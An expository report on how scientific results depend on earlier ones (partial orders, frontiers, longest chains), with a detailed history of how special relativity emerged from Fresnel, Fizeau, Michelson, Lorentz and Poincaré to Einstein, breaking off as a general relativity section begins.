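# How scientific discoveries depend on earlier results, and whether one mind could leap ahead of its field

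## What it means for knowledge to be partially ordered

Scientific results build on earlier results. A chemist who measures a liquid's boiling point relies on the thermometer, an agreed temperature scale and a way of purifying the liquid, all of which other people had to work out first. Researchers can therefore reach results only in certain orders, though seldom in just one. The thermometer had to come before the boiling point measurement, but the microscope could have come before or after either. Mathematicians call this kind of arrangement a partial order, and a participant in a 2014 discussion of very capable AI applied the term to knowledge as a whole.

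How far ahead of their fields did the people behind famous discoveries really get, and how? Could one very capable person or AI get ahead of a field's accumulated work, or would they have to wait for the same instruments, measurements and minor results as everyone else?

### The terms

A *result* is anything a field can build on: a theorem, a measurement, a method, an instrument, a dataset or a concept. The boiling point of ethanol, about 78 °C at sea level, is a result, and so is the thermometer that shows it. A *prerequisite* is a result that researchers must have in hand before they can reach another by a given route. A biologist who wants to count the bacteria in a drop of pond water by looking at them needs a microscope first. The words "by a given route" matter, because the same biologist could spread the drop on nutrient jelly, wait a day or two and count the colonies that appear.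 That is an *alternative route*, a different set of prerequisites that leads to the same result. (Or to nearly the same one: many bacteria never grow on jelly, so the colony count usually comes out lower.)

Prerequisites put results into a *partial order*, in which some pairs of items have a fixed order and others have none. The thermometer must come before the boiling point and the microscope before the count by eye, but neither instrument has to come before the other. Karger and Lynch (2000), in *Mathematics for Computer Science*, define a partial order as a relation that meets three conditions. It must be reflexive, meaning that every item bears the relation to itself, which is only a formality for discoveries. It must be transitive, meaning that if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C. It must also be antisymmetric, meaning that two different items cannot each come before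 the other. Antisymmetry looks doubtful for science, since better thermometers helped physicists develop a theory of heat, which then helped them build better thermometers. The loop disappears if each generation of thermometer is counted as a separate result.

In a total order, by contrast, every pair of items has a fixed order, like the years of a calendar. University curricula show the difference. Zuev and Stavrinides (2025), in *Breadth, Depth, and Flux of Course-Prerequisite Networks*, draw an arrow from each course to the courses that require it, for instance from differential geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They delete any arrow that a longer path makes redundant. The diagram then allows exactly one sequence of courses only if a single path runs through all of them, and they point out that real curricula have no natural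 single sequence. Mathematicians draw the same kind of diagram for the theorems behind a long proof, and researchers who study innovation draw one from citations between documents.

The *frontier* consists of the results not yet reached whose prerequisites have all been met. For a laboratory with a good thermometer but no microscope, the frontier includes the boiling point of a newly purified liquid but not a visual count of individual bacteria. In *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, Doignon and Falmagne (2015) define this idea exactly for school subjects. They list the types of problem in a subject and the combinations of types that a student could have mastered, which they call knowledge states. The "outer fringe" of a state contains the types that a student in that state could learn next. In their example of ten problem types from beginning algebra, only 34 of the 1,024 conceivable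 combinations are states. In one of these states, a student can add integers, find equivalent fractions, multiply a decimal by a whole number, plot a point and graph integer functions. The outer fringe of that state consists of multiplying two binomials, simplifying quotients with exponents, and graphing a line from its equation.

Doignon and Falmagne report that a student succeeds in learning an item picked from the fringe with a probability of about 0.93, based on hundreds of thousands of assessments in ALEKS, an online teaching system that uses the theory. We shouldn't expect a rate this high in research. Teachers already know which parts of algebra depend on which others, but a scientist has to guess which unsolved problems are within reach and may spend years on one that is not.

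Their algebra example also shows that a partial order does not fully describe knowledge, because students can reach the same skill by different routes. Graphing a line has two minimal sets of prerequisites. Both include plotting points, integer addition, equivalent fractions and decimal multiplication, but one adds graphing integer functions and the other adds binomials and exponents. Suppose two students can graph a line, and each has learned only one of these sets. The skills they share include graphing a line but neither full set of prerequisites, so no student could be in the state of knowing only those shared skills. This cannot happen under a true partial order, since Garrett Birkhoff proved in 1937 that partial orders correspond exactly to the structures in which both the union and the overlap of any two states are also states. Strictly, then, a partial order describes a particular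 route through knowledge, and anyone who claims that one result had to come after another needs to explain which route they assume.

The *longest chain* is the sequence of dependent steps that takes the most time, and so sets the earliest possible date of a result however many people work on it. To test an infected sample by traditional methods, for example, hospital technicians grow the bacteria for about a day and then expose them to antibiotics for about another day. Extra staff can process more samples, but they cannot get any one patient's result in much less than two days.

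MIT OpenCourseWare's *Directed Acyclic Graphs & Scheduling* (2015), a textbook chapter, uses the example of a man putting on ten garments for a formal occasion. With enough helpers, he can put on socks, underwear and shirt in the first round, trousers and tie in the second, shoes and belt in the third, and the jacket in the fourth. He cannot finish in three rounds, however many helpers he has, because the shirt, trousers, belt and jacket form a chain in which each must go on after the one before. In general, if all steps take equally long and there are enough helpers, the shortest possible time equals the number of steps in the longest chain. The chapter also proves that any set of *n* tasks contains either a chain of more than √*n* tasks or a group of at least √*n* tasks that don't depend on one another. A field with 10,000 results must therefore contain either more than 100 that had to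 come one after another or at least 100 with no fixed order among them.

Work outside the longest chain can still be indispensable. The man in the example needs his tie as much as his belt, but he has some freedom about when to put it on. *Order in Innovation* (Ho, Price and colleagues, 2023), which looked for the longest chains behind eight vaccines, makes the same point about research. A contribution far from the chain can still be important, but it is less likely to have determined how quickly the work progressed.

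### Three senses of "depends on"

"B depends on A" can be a logical claim, that nobody can derive or test B without A. It can also be a historical claim, that B's discoverer used A. Or it can be a counterfactual claim, that without A, B would have come later or not at all.

Logical, historical and counterfactual dependence can differ even in ordinary cases. Suppose a chemist measures a boiling point with a mercury thermometer. The measurement depends logically on some way to compare temperatures, and historically on that particular thermometer. Its counterfactual dependence on the thermometer is slight, because if the thermometer had been broken, the chemist would have borrowed an electronic one from next door and taken the measurement perhaps five minutes later.

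If B depends on A logically, A is part of every route to B, as plotting points is part of both routes to graphing a line. If B depends on A historically, A is part of the route that someone took, and so belongs to the *predecessor work*, meaning the earlier results a discovery drew on, whether or not anyone remembers their authors. The counterfactual question is how much longer the next best route would have been than the one taken.

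Each sense requires different evidence, all of it hard to get. Readers can usually see what an argument or experiment relies on, but claiming that a result logically depends on an earlier one means ruling out every other route to it, including routes nobody has looked for. Letters, notebooks and references are evidence of historical dependence, but people leave out sources they used and cite papers they never opened. Ho and colleagues mention studies suggesting that authors may have copied the text of over 70% of their references from other publications.

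Counterfactual dependence is the hardest to establish. A medical trial compares patients who received a treatment with similar patients who did not. Ho and colleagues argue that innovation has no natural control group, because ideas are easy to adopt and cross every barrier. *Multiple discovery*, in which two or more people reach the same result independently, is a partial substitute. If two people each found B on their own, losing either of them would probably have delayed it little. But this does not show that B could have been found without A, since both people may have needed A to find it.

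### A worked example

A small invented research programme shows how much these distinctions matter. Its target is a result T, and four other results lead up to it.

| Result | Prerequisites | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | 3 years of thought |
| B | none | 1 year of preparation, then a 4-year observation |
| C | A | 4 years of thought |
| D | A and B | 2 years of thought |
| T | C and D | 1 year of thought |

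A must come before C and D, B must come before D, and T must come last. A and B can come in either order, as can B and C, and C and D, so five sequences satisfy the prerequisites.

A single researcher can work on other steps while the observation runs. She prepares the observation in year 1 and starts it. During the next four years she completes A and does the first year of C. When the observation ends, she still has three years of C, two of D and one of T to do. She is never idle, so she finishes after 11 years, the sum of all the work (3 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 1). The dependencies also allow her to complete A and C before preparing the observation, but she would then have nothing to do during the four years it runs and would finish after 15 years.

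With unlimited researchers, each step can start as soon as its last prerequisite is finished. A is then finished at year 3 and B at year 5. C takes four years after A, and D takes two years after B, so both are finished at year 7, and T at year 8. The chain through A and C is tied for longest with the chain through B and D, so reaching T sooner would require shortening both. Unlimited researchers reach T three years sooner than one person would.

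If a single researcher thinks ten times faster, her thinking and preparation take a tenth of the time, but the observation still takes four years. She prepares it in 0.1 years, finishes A and C long before it ends, and then needs 0.2 years for D and 0.1 for T. The total is 4.4 years, so she finishes only 2.5 times faster. At a thousand times the speed she would need 4.004 years, and no speed could bring the total below four. Equally fast colleagues would not help her, because once she has finished A and C, the remaining work cannot start until the observation ends.

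The calculation changes if there is another route to B. Suppose three years of pure thought, perhaps a derivation from published data, can replace both the preparation and the observation. The fast researcher then has 13 years' worth of thinking to do and does it in 1.3 years.

| Who works on it | B by observation | B by thought |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 11 years | 13 years |
| Unlimited researchers | 8 years | 8 years |
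| One researcher, ten times faster | 4.4 years | 1.3 years |

The new route leaves the ordinary researcher worse off, because she can do other work while an observation runs but not while she is thinking. It does not help the large field, because the chain through A and C still takes eight years. Only the fast thinker has a reason to look for it, since it makes her more than three times faster than she already was. A field might therefore have good reasons not to explore such a route, so its absence from the historical record would be weak evidence that it does not exist.

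The same numbers show how the senses of dependence differ. If the field reaches T with the help of the observation, T depends on the observation historically but not logically, since researchers could have worked out B by thought alone. Counterfactually, the large field would have reached T just as soon without the observation, while a researcher working alone would have taken two years longer.

The example is simpler than real research in at least two ways, because everyone knows the steps and their durations beforehand and no attempt fails. In real research, a very capable thinker might gain more than the table shows by avoiding dead ends that take others decades. The gain might also be smaller, if the only way to find out which steps exist is to run experiments that take time.

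### Three ways of being ahead

A scientist can be ahead of the field by being the first to combine prerequisites that are all available. In the example, suppose others have already published C and D. Whoever first combines them gets to T before anyone else, and it may take rare insight to see that they belong together. But T was on the frontier, and a rival who saw the same connection would have needed one year to reach it.

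Supplying missing prerequisites oneself is a different achievement. If the field has published only A and C, a person can get ahead by preparing and carrying out the observation, working out D and then reaching T, which takes eight years at ordinary speed. A person can also get ahead by finding an alternative route, like the researcher who reaches B by thought while everyone else waits for the observation.

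A *leap* means reaching a result before the field has supplied all the prerequisites of the usual route. A researcher can leap by supplying the missing prerequisites or by finding an alternative route. Being the first to combine existing results does not count as a leap, however brilliant the combination. After a leap, colleagues who lack B and D may be unable to check T or see what it is for. T is then a *premature discovery*, a result that contemporaries cannot connect to what they already accept.

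It is not always clear whether a discoverer combined existing results or supplied a missing one. Concepts count as results, so one could describe the decisive idea in any discovery as a missing prerequisite that the discoverer supplied, which would make every discovery a leap. To keep the distinction useful, an idea should count as a separate prerequisite only if other people could have built on it apart from the discovery in question. Some cases will still be arguable.

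This distinction applies to every case below, from special relativity in 1905 to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Understanding each discovery requires knowing which prerequisites already existed, who had supplied them, and whether the discoverer combined them, added to them or found a way around them.

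## Special relativity, 1905

Special relativity is the theory of space and time that Albert Einstein published in 1905, when he was a 26-year-old examiner at the Swiss patent office in Bern. It rests on two principles. The laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves at a steady speed in a straight line, and light in empty space has the same speed, about 300,000 kilometres per second, for all of them. Einstein reconciled these principles by giving up the assumption that everyone agrees on how much time has passed and on which distant events happen at the same moment. Under that assumption, if a passenger on a train moving at 30 metres per second throws a ball forward at 10, someone beside the track sees it move at 40. Light from the train's headlamp would gain the same 30 metres per second, which would contradict the second principle.

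Special relativity came out of the electrodynamics of moving bodies, a busy field that studied how light, electricity and magnetism behave when the source, the observer or the material in between is moving. In *The Genesis of the Theory of Relativity*, the historian Darrigol (2005) rejects the popular accounts that the theory was one man's flash of insight or that a single experiment forced it. He also rejects the account that Einstein reached it by philosophical criticism alone.

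### Starlight, prisms and moving water

The English astronomer James Bradley found in 1728 that every star seems to shift its position slightly over the year. An astronomer on the moving Earth has to tilt the telescope forward, just as someone walking through vertical rain has to tilt an umbrella forward. The Earth moves at about 30 kilometres per second, one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so the tilt is only roughly a ninetieth of the Moon's apparent width. Any later theory of light had to explain this effect, called aberration. Thomas Young and Augustin Fresnel, who founded the wave theory of light in the early nineteenth century, thought that a medium called the aether carried light as air carries sound. They could explain aberration if the Earth passed through the aether without disturbing it.

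In that case an aether wind of 30 kilometres per second blows through every laboratory and should slightly change how a glass prism bends light. François Arago looked for the change and found none. Darrigol leaves open whether Arago's measurements were precise enough to detect it, but Fresnel believed the result and in 1818 explained it by supposing that a moving transparent material carries the aether along at a fraction 1 − 1/*n*² of the material's speed. Here *n* is the refractive index, the factor by which light slows down in the material. With exactly this fraction, the Earth's motion changes light's travel time between two points of an apparatus by the same amount on every path. The quickest path, which is the one light takes, therefore stays the same.

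Physicists kept Fresnel's formula after they abandoned his reason for it. He derived it from the density of the aether inside glass, but Éleuthère Mascart noted in the 1870s that this reasoning fails because *n* differs between colours. George Stokes had argued for a rival theory in the 1840s, in which the aether clings to the Earth's surface, so that no aether wind blows in the laboratory.

Hippolyte Fizeau tested the partial drag directly in 1850 and published the result the next year. He split a beam of light in two, sent one half with a stream of water and the other half against it, and brought them back together to form bright and dark fringes. The fringes shift sideways if the water speeds up one half and slows down the other. They shifted by about as much as Fresnel's formula required. By 1851 physicists had a correct formula and a measurement that agreed with it, but their explanation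 was wrong.

### Maxwell's equations and the missing wind

Between 1861 and 1873 James Clerk Maxwell united electricity and magnetism in one set of equations. The equations allow waves whose speed can be calculated from two constants measured with electrical apparatus. That speed matched the speed of light, so Maxwell concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave. This speed, *c*, appears throughout the later work, although physicists at first took it to be relative to the aether.

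Maxwell's own theory differed from the one students now learn under his name. Darrigol explains that Maxwell treated aether and matter as one medium with one velocity, which appeared in his equations for moving bodies. Moving matter therefore dragged the aether along completely. The theory worked well for magnets and coils but contradicted Fizeau's result. Most German physicists ignored it until 1888, when Heinrich Hertz produced electromagnetic waves with an electric oscillator.

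Albert Michelson meanwhile looked for the aether wind with an instrument of his own design. It sends light out and back along two arms at right angles. If the wind has speed *v* and blows along an arm of length *L*, the round trip takes

*L*/(*c* − *v*) + *L*/(*c* + *v*) = (2*L*/*c*) / (1 − *v*²/*c*²),

while the trip across the wind takes (2*L*/*c*) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), which is slightly less. The difference depends on *v*²/*c*², about one part in a hundred million, and physicists call an effect of this size second-order. Fresnel's formula removes only first-order effects, those that depend on *v*/*c*. Michelson found no difference in 1881, but he had overlooked the delay in the arm that lies across the wind, and with the correction his experiment settled nothing. In 1886 he and Edward Morley repeated Fizeau's experiment and confirmed Fresnel's drag much more precisely. In 1887 they repeated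 the search for the wind with a better instrument, and again there was no wind. The same two people had now confirmed Fresnel's nearly stationary aether one year and contradicted it the next.

George Francis FitzGerald in Dublin proposed in 1889 that objects shrink along their direction of motion by the factor √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), which makes the two trips take equally long. At the Earth's speed, a one-metre arm would shrink by about five millionths of a millimetre. Hendrik Lorentz, the leading Dutch physicist, had the same idea independently in 1892. Several other discoveries in this story were also made independently by more than one person.

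In 1887 Woldemar Voigt, in Göttingen, was studying waves in an elastic medium and looked for new coordinates that would leave the wave equation unchanged for a moving observer. His transformation included a new time variable, *t* − *vx*/*c*², and differs from that of special relativity only by an overall scale factor. Voigt attached no special meaning to the new variable, and hardly anyone noticed it. Lorentz had not noticed it either when he later worked out the same expression.

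### From local time to the full transformation

In 1892 Lorentz published a theory that separated matter from the aether, which Maxwell had treated together. In this theory the aether never moves, and matter consists of charged particles that travel through it without disturbing it. When light enters glass, it makes the particles vibrate and send out waves of their own, and the combined wave travels more slowly than the original. Lorentz calculated what happens if the glass moves, and found that the combined wave travels at the speed that Fresnel's formula gives. Light therefore behaves as if the glass dragged the aether, even though the aether stays still.

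To make such calculations manageable, he rewrote the equations in new variables. By 1895 he had shown that, to first order, electromagnetism follows the same equations in a laboratory moving at speed *v* as in one at rest in the aether, provided that one replaces position and time by

*x*′ = *x* − *vt*,  *t*′ = *t* − *vx*/*c*².

Lorentz called *t*′ the "local time" because it depends on position. The first formula was centuries old and only converts distances to those a passenger would measure from the moving train. The second was a mathematical aid, and Lorentz did not suppose that any clock would show local time.

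Local time accounted for all the first-order failures to detect the aether wind, but for Michelson and Morley's result Lorentz still needed the contraction as a separate hypothesis. In 1904 he published a version that holds at any speed below that of light. In modern notation it reads

*x*′ = *γ*(*x* − *vt*),  *y*′ = *y*,  *z*′ = *z*,  *t*′ = *γ*(*t* − *vx*/*c*²),  with *γ* = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

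Only *γ* is new. It exceeds 1 by five parts in a billion at the Earth's orbital speed, and is about 1.15 at half the speed of light. In the formula for *x*′ it includes the contraction, which is no longer separate, and in the formula for *t*′ it changes the rate of time. To the accuracy of the 1895 formula, local time runs at the ordinary rate but starts from a different zero in each place. In the 1904 formula, a clock that moves with the laboratory is at *x* = *vt*, so it runs slow, showing *t*′ = *γ*(*t* − *v*²*t*/*c*²) = *t*/*γ*.

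Scholars disagree about how much of this Lorentz saw. In *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity*, the mathematician Giacomini (2025) points out that Lorentz derived a longer period for moving electromagnetic oscillators, and infers that by 1904 local time was the time of real clocks. Darrigol thinks that Lorentz continued to treat the transformed quantities as properties of a fictitious system at rest. Lorentz's later testimony favours Darrigol's view, since in a 1915 note he blamed his failure to find relativity on having clung to the idea that only *t* was the true time.

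By 1900, Joseph Larmor in Cambridge had reached most of the same transformation from a similar theory and alluded to the slowing of moving clocks. Neither he nor Lorentz had a complete system. Lorentz's formulas for electric charges and currents contained an error, and he had to assume that every force, including whatever holds solid bodies together, responds to motion through the aether just as electric forces do.

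### Poincaré's clocks

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré served on the Bureau des Longitudes, which used telegraph signals to compare clocks in distant places. In 1898 he argued that people have no direct sense of whether two distant events are simultaneous. They decide by convention, for example by assuming that light travels equally fast in all directions. In 1900 he used this idea to explain Lorentz's local time.

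Suppose two observers a distance *L* apart move through the aether at speed *v*, one ahead of the other. Unaware that they are moving, they exchange light signals and set their clocks assuming that the signal takes equally long each way. But the forward signal takes *L*/(*c* − *v*) and the return signal *L*/(*c* + *v*). Their clocks therefore disagree by half the difference between these times, which to first order is *vL*/*c*², the term that Lorentz subtracted. For clocks 1,000 kilometres apart along the direction of the Earth's motion, the disagreement is about a third of a microsecond. On this reading, local time is what clocks show when the observers who set them this way cannot detect their own motion.

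Poincaré also held, from at least 1899, that optical experiments would never reveal motion through the aether, however precise they were. According to Darrigol, no other physicist then accepted the principle in this form. Lorentz's 1904 paper gave Poincaré the means to satisfy it. In a note of 5 June 1905 and a long memoir that appeared in 1906, Poincaré corrected Lorentz's formulas for charges and currents and named the result the Lorentz transformation. He also showed that such transformations form a group, which means that doing one after another gives a third of the same kind and that each can be undone. He used this to rule out the extra scale factor that distinguishes Voigt's version and that Lorentz had left open through most of his paper.

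He nevertheless kept the aether. In his view, clocks at rest in it showed the true time and all other clocks showed an apparent time, even though no experiment could distinguish the two kinds.

### Why moving water drags light by 0.43 of its speed

The transformation contains a new rule for adding speeds. Suppose something moves at speed *w* past the track, so that *x* = *wt*. Dividing the formula for *x*′ by the one for *t*′ gives its speed as measured on the train:

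*u* = (*w* − *v*) / (1 − *wv*/*c*²).

Solving for *w* gives the speed past the track of something that moves at *u* inside the train:

*w* = (*u* + *v*) / (1 + *uv*/*c*²).

For the ball on the train, the result is about a ten-trillionth of a metre per second less than 40 metres per second. For light in empty space, *u* = *c*, so *w* = *c* whatever the speed of the train.

In Fizeau's experiment the water takes the place of the train. Light moves through still water at *c*/*n*. If the water flows at *v* in the same direction, the speed of the light past the tube is

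*w* = (*c*/*n* + *v*) / (1 + *v*/(*nc*)).

Since *v* is tiny compared with *c*, dividing by 1 + *v*/(*nc*) is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 − *v*/(*nc*):

*w* ≈ (*c*/*n* + *v*)(1 − *v*/(*nc*)) = *c*/*n* + *v* − *v*/*n*² − *v*²/(*nc*).

The last term is negligible, which leaves

*w* ≈ *c*/*n* + *v*(1 − 1/*n*²).

This is Fresnel's formula. For water *n* is 1.33, so *n*² is about 1.77 and the fraction is 1 − 0.565, or about 0.43. If the water flows at 7 metres per second, light travelling with it gains 3 metres per second on its speed of about 225,000 kilometres per second. The neglected terms add up to less than a ten-millionth of a metre per second.

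Fresnel had obtained this fraction from the density of the aether, and Lorentz from the vibrations of charged particles. Einstein published the addition rule in 1905, and Max von Laue soon afterwards used it to derive the drag in this way. The three derivations share hardly any prerequisites, so they are alternative routes to one result in the strict sense.

### What Einstein had read

Einstein's 1905 paper has no list of references, and he kept no drafts, so the evidence for what he had read comes from letters and later statements. The editors of the Einstein Papers, the scholarly edition of his writings and letters, find good evidence that by 1902 he had read or was reading Lorentz's 1895 book, several works by Hertz, Hermann von Helmholtz and Paul Drude, and an 1898 survey by Wilhelm Wien that described both Fizeau's experiment and Michelson and Morley's. They also list a work by Voigt,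 but it dates from 1896 and is not his paper with the transformation. Einstein had also read *Science and Hypothesis*, a popular book in which Poincaré denies absolute time and mentions the problem of distant simultaneity. A friend who read it with him recalled that it kept them "breathless for weeks on end".

It is less clear whether Einstein knew Lorentz's 1904 paper. According to a note in the 1913 reprint of his own paper, he did not. In a February 1955 letter to his biographer Carl Seelig, quoted in the Einstein Papers, he wrote that he had known only Lorentz's work of 1895, and not Lorentz's later work or Poincaré's follow-up to it. His account has a little independent support. According to the editors' notes to *Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* in the Einstein Papers, his symbols for the speed of light and many other quantities match those in Lorentz's 1895 book.

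The cosmologist Tony Rothman, writing in American Scientist (2006), doubts Einstein's memory. He points to a sentence in the 1905 paper about the agreement between "Lorentz's theory" and the principle of relativity, which he reads as referring to the 1904 work. But Lorentz had published the foundations of his theory in 1895, so the sentence could refer to the earlier work instead. Giacomini has a better argument. In February 1905 the *Beiblätter*, a journal of abstracts, published a clear German summary of Lorentz's 1904 paper by Richard Gans. The university library in Bern held the journal, and Einstein wrote fourteen reviews for it in the first half of that year. It is therefore quite likely that he could have seen the summary, though this doesn't show that he did.

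Giacomini also suggests that Poincaré's note of 5 June, which could have reached Bern by the middle of the month, may have spurred Einstein to finish the manuscript that the *Annalen der Physik* received on 30 June. There is no direct evidence for this. Giacomini himself mentions a letter from May in which Einstein told a friend that he had a paper in draft on a new conception of space and time, so Poincaré's note could at most have hurried him.

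Einstein derived the transformation from his own two principles and did not need anyone else's formula for it, so the doubt about 1904 has limited bearing on what the theory depended on. If his account is true, nearly everything he used was in print by 1902, which also makes the theory a tempting test for language models trained only on older text.

### What Einstein added

Einstein tried other approaches first. In the autumn of 1901 he was still planning an experiment to detect motion through the aether. After he gave up on the aether, he tried the idea that light moves at a fixed speed relative to its source, as a ball does relative to the thrower. That would have satisfied the principle of relativity, but he found that light from an accelerating source could then turn back on itself. He said in a 1922 lecture, which survives only in a listener's notes, that he found the answer around the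 time of a conversation with his friend Michele Besso in the spring of 1905. He wrote the paper in five or six weeks.

The paper opens with a magnet and a coil of wire. Moving either towards the other produces a current that depends only on their relative motion. Yet Lorentz's theory gave two different explanations, an electric field if the magnet moved through the aether and a magnetic force on the charges if the coil did. Other physicists knew this and were not troubled. Einstein thought that a theory should not contain a distinction that matches no observable difference, so he dropped the aether.

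Without an aether to give light a definite speed, Einstein assumed that speed as his second principle. He then defined two distant clocks, at A and B, as agreeing if a light signal takes as long by those clocks to travel from A to B as from B to A. Poincaré had described the same procedure, but he thought that moving observers who followed it would make an undetectable mistake. Einstein saw no mistake, because there is no truer time against which to judge their clocks. Two observers in relative motion will disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, and both are right. Einstein derived the whole transformation from the two principles and this definition, without using Maxwell's equations, and only then showed that those equations fit it.

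Some consequences were also new. Einstein showed that a clock which travels round a closed loop returns showing less elapsed time than one that stayed put. According to the unsigned MathPages essay *What Was New in Einstein’s EMB Paper?* (EMB stands for "electrodynamics of moving bodies"), this is the clearest sign that he had gone beyond a convention about coordinates, since the two clocks meet again and anyone can compare them. In September he added the equivalence of mass and energy. A lamp emits two equal flashes in opposite directions, with total energy *J*. For someone moving past at speed *v* along the line of the flashes, the total is *γJ*. The extra (*γ* − 1)*J* must come from the lamp's kinetic energy, which is (*γ* − 1)*mc*². Since the lamp's speed has not changed, its mass must have fallen by *J*/*c*².

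Poincaré had come close to this in 1900. He treated the energy of light as a fluid whose mass was the energy divided by *c*², but he called the fluid fictitious and used it to argue that something was wrong with Lorentz's theory. Einstein acknowledged Poincaré's paper in 1906.

Darrigol lists who had which pieces before Einstein. Alfred Bucherer, Emil Cohn and Max Abraham were German physicists who worked on the same problems.

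| Idea | Who had it |
|---|---|
| The principle of relativity | Poincaré, Bucherer |
| The transformation | Lorentz and Larmor (most of it), Poincaré (all of it) |
| No aether | Cohn, Bucherer |
| Local time as something physical | Poincaré, Cohn, Abraham |
| Slow-running clocks | Larmor and Cohn (in passing) |
| The motion of very fast electrons | Lorentz, Poincaré |

In this report's terms, Einstein was the first to combine results that were already available, not someone who leapt ahead. The definition of simultaneity by light signals, the part of his idea of time that others could have built on separately, was already in print. He added the decision to treat all the clocks alike. One could call that decision a missing prerequisite that he supplied, but it is hard to separate from the theory itself.

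### The argument over credit

The mathematician Edmund Whittaker titled the relativity chapter of his 1953 history "The Relativity Theory of Poincaré and Lorentz", and credited Einstein with little beyond exact formulas for aberration and the Doppler effect, the change in the colour of light from a moving source. Einstein declined to argue. Horton (2008), in *Credit for relativity theory*, a letter to the magazine *Physics Today*, quotes him as saying that if Whittaker convinced others, "that is their own affair". Horton thinks experts settled the matter long ago, citing Wolfgang Pauli, whose review of relativity credits Einstein with an "entirely novel, and much more profound understanding of the whole problem".

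Giacomini cites Pauli in support of the opposing view. Pauli's review, first published in German in 1921, credits Poincaré with stating the principle of relativity and analysing the group, and Giacomini reads it as restoring Poincaré as a cofounder. Both sides quote Pauli fairly, since he credited Poincaré with the mathematics and a principle, and Einstein with the understanding. Darrigol's verdict is roughly the same. In the years after 1905, some physicists saw relativity as an achievement shared by Lorentz and Einstein, but not Poincaré. German authors often wrote of the "Lorentz–Einstein theory", and Wien proposed the two for a joint Nobel Prize in 1912 because he found their merits "comparable", as MathPages' *Who Invented Relativity?* reports.

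Einstein and Lorentz disagreed about whether the theory would have come without Einstein. In a 1955 letter to Seelig, quoted in *Convergences and Divergences* (2025), a study of Einstein and Poincaré, Einstein described the theory as "ripe for discovery in 1905" and cited Lorentz and Poincaré as the reason. In the published discussion from a 1927 conference on the Michelson–Morley experiment, Lorentz reportedly called relativity solely Einstein's work and said Einstein would have conceived it even if none of his predecessors had done theirs.

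Lorentz's remark deserves little weight as history. He was famously courteous, and he was answering a compliment from Michelson. Max Born, who knew both Lorentz and Einstein, thought Lorentz sometimes professed agreement with Einstein just to avoid arguments. Einstein's writings also contradict the remark. In 1912 he wrote that he had taken the constancy of the speed of light from Lorentz's theory, and he named Fizeau's experiment among the evidence for it.

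Giacomini goes further than Einstein did, arguing that the real revolution was Maxwell's electrodynamics and that special relativity followed from it almost inevitably. In his account, Poincaré and Einstein built logically equivalent theories. Poincaré assumed that Maxwell's equations hold for every steadily moving observer and deduced that the speed of light is constant, while Einstein did the reverse.

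Maxwell's equations as he left them, with an aether that matter drags along, do not lead to relativity. Physicists first had to replace them with Lorentz's version of the 1890s, which, according to Darrigol, followers of Maxwell found unthinkable. Starting from electromagnetism also requires the assumption that all other forces obey the same transformation, which Lorentz and Poincaré both made. An argument from clocks and signals gives this result for every force, including those nobody has discovered yet. Einstein considered his main novelty to be that the transformation concerned space and time in general, not only Maxwell's equations.

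Without Einstein, the equations would almost certainly have appeared when they did, since Poincaré published them the same month Einstein finished his paper. It is harder to judge how long the new view of time would have taken. Poincaré lived until 1912 without adopting it. Born recalled that he knew the Lorentz transformation well when he read Einstein's paper, but still found its reasoning "a revelation". On the other hand, Cohn had already dropped the aether and noted that local time is the time in which light travels equally fast in all directions. Early in 1905, mathematicians in Göttingen, including Hermann Minkowski, who later recast the theory in four dimensions, spent two meetings on a lecture in which Poincaré had stated the principle of relativity. A delay of a few years seems more plausible than one of decades, but that is a guess based on who was working on what.

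### What was missing in 1850

Someone looking for special relativity in 1850 would already have had several results to work with. Galileo had argued two centuries earlier, at least for mechanics, that steady motion is undetectable from inside a closed cabin. Michael Faraday had described the magnet and the coil in 1831. Aberration, Arago's null result and Fresnel's formula were in print, and Fizeau was running his experiment.

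Most of the intermediate steps that physicists actually took toward special relativity were still missing. Nobody had Maxwell's equations, so nobody knew that the speed of light follows from the laws of electricity. There was no theory of charged particles in a stationary aether, so physicists had neither the concept of local time nor the puzzle of a magnet and a conductor, where the explanation of the current depends on which of the two is moving. All the known null results came from first-order experiments, and Fresnel had explained them. Michelson's instrument, which revealed the problem at second order, was three decades away.

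There may have been a shorter route, however. Giacomini remarks that Einstein could have postulated simply that some limiting speed exists, and left it to experiment to show that light travels at that speed. The mathematics for this appeared in 1910, when Wladimir Ignatowski showed how far one can get without mentioning light. If no steadily moving observer is special, and space and time are the same everywhere and in all directions, then speeds must combine by the rule

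*w* = (*u* + *v*) / (1 + *kuv*),

where *k* is an unknown constant. If *k* is zero, speeds simply add. The proof needs only algebra that any good mathematician of 1850 knew.

Fizeau's experiment then gives the value of *k*. For light in slowly moving water, the rule gives *w* ≈ *c*/*n* + *v*(1 − *kc*²/*n*²). Fizeau found that the light gained a fraction of the water's speed close to 1 − 1/*n*², so *k* must be close to 1/*c*², and the Lorentz transformation follows. In principle, someone could therefore have derived the kinematics of special relativity in 1851 from a symmetry principle and one measurement of light in running water.

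Nobody tried because the experiment looked like support for the aether, from which Fresnel had predicted the result three decades earlier. It gave no one a reason to doubt that speeds simply add. Physicists also could not have tested the theory further. A clock moving at the Earth's orbital speed loses one second in about six years, far less than the errors of the best chronometers of the time, and physicists had no particles fast enough to show a larger effect until they identified the electron at the end of the century. A paper proposing the theory in 1851 would probably have been a premature discovery, with one correct consequence that physicists already explained another way.

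## General relativity, 1907 to 1915

General relativity is the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in November 1915. Isaac Newton had described gravity as a force that every mass exerts on every other, instantly and at any distance. In Einstein's theory, matter and energy curve space and time, and falling bodies follow the straightest paths that the curvature allows. The two theories predict almost exactly the same paths for a thrown ball or the Earth, but slightly different ones for Mercury, the planet closest to the Sun, and for starlight that passes near the Sun.

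Special relativity had made a new theory of gravity necessary, because in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly, but observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same instant. Einstein's solution drew on a branch of geometry that mathematicians had developed for other purposes, and on several results from physics and astronomy.

### The geometry

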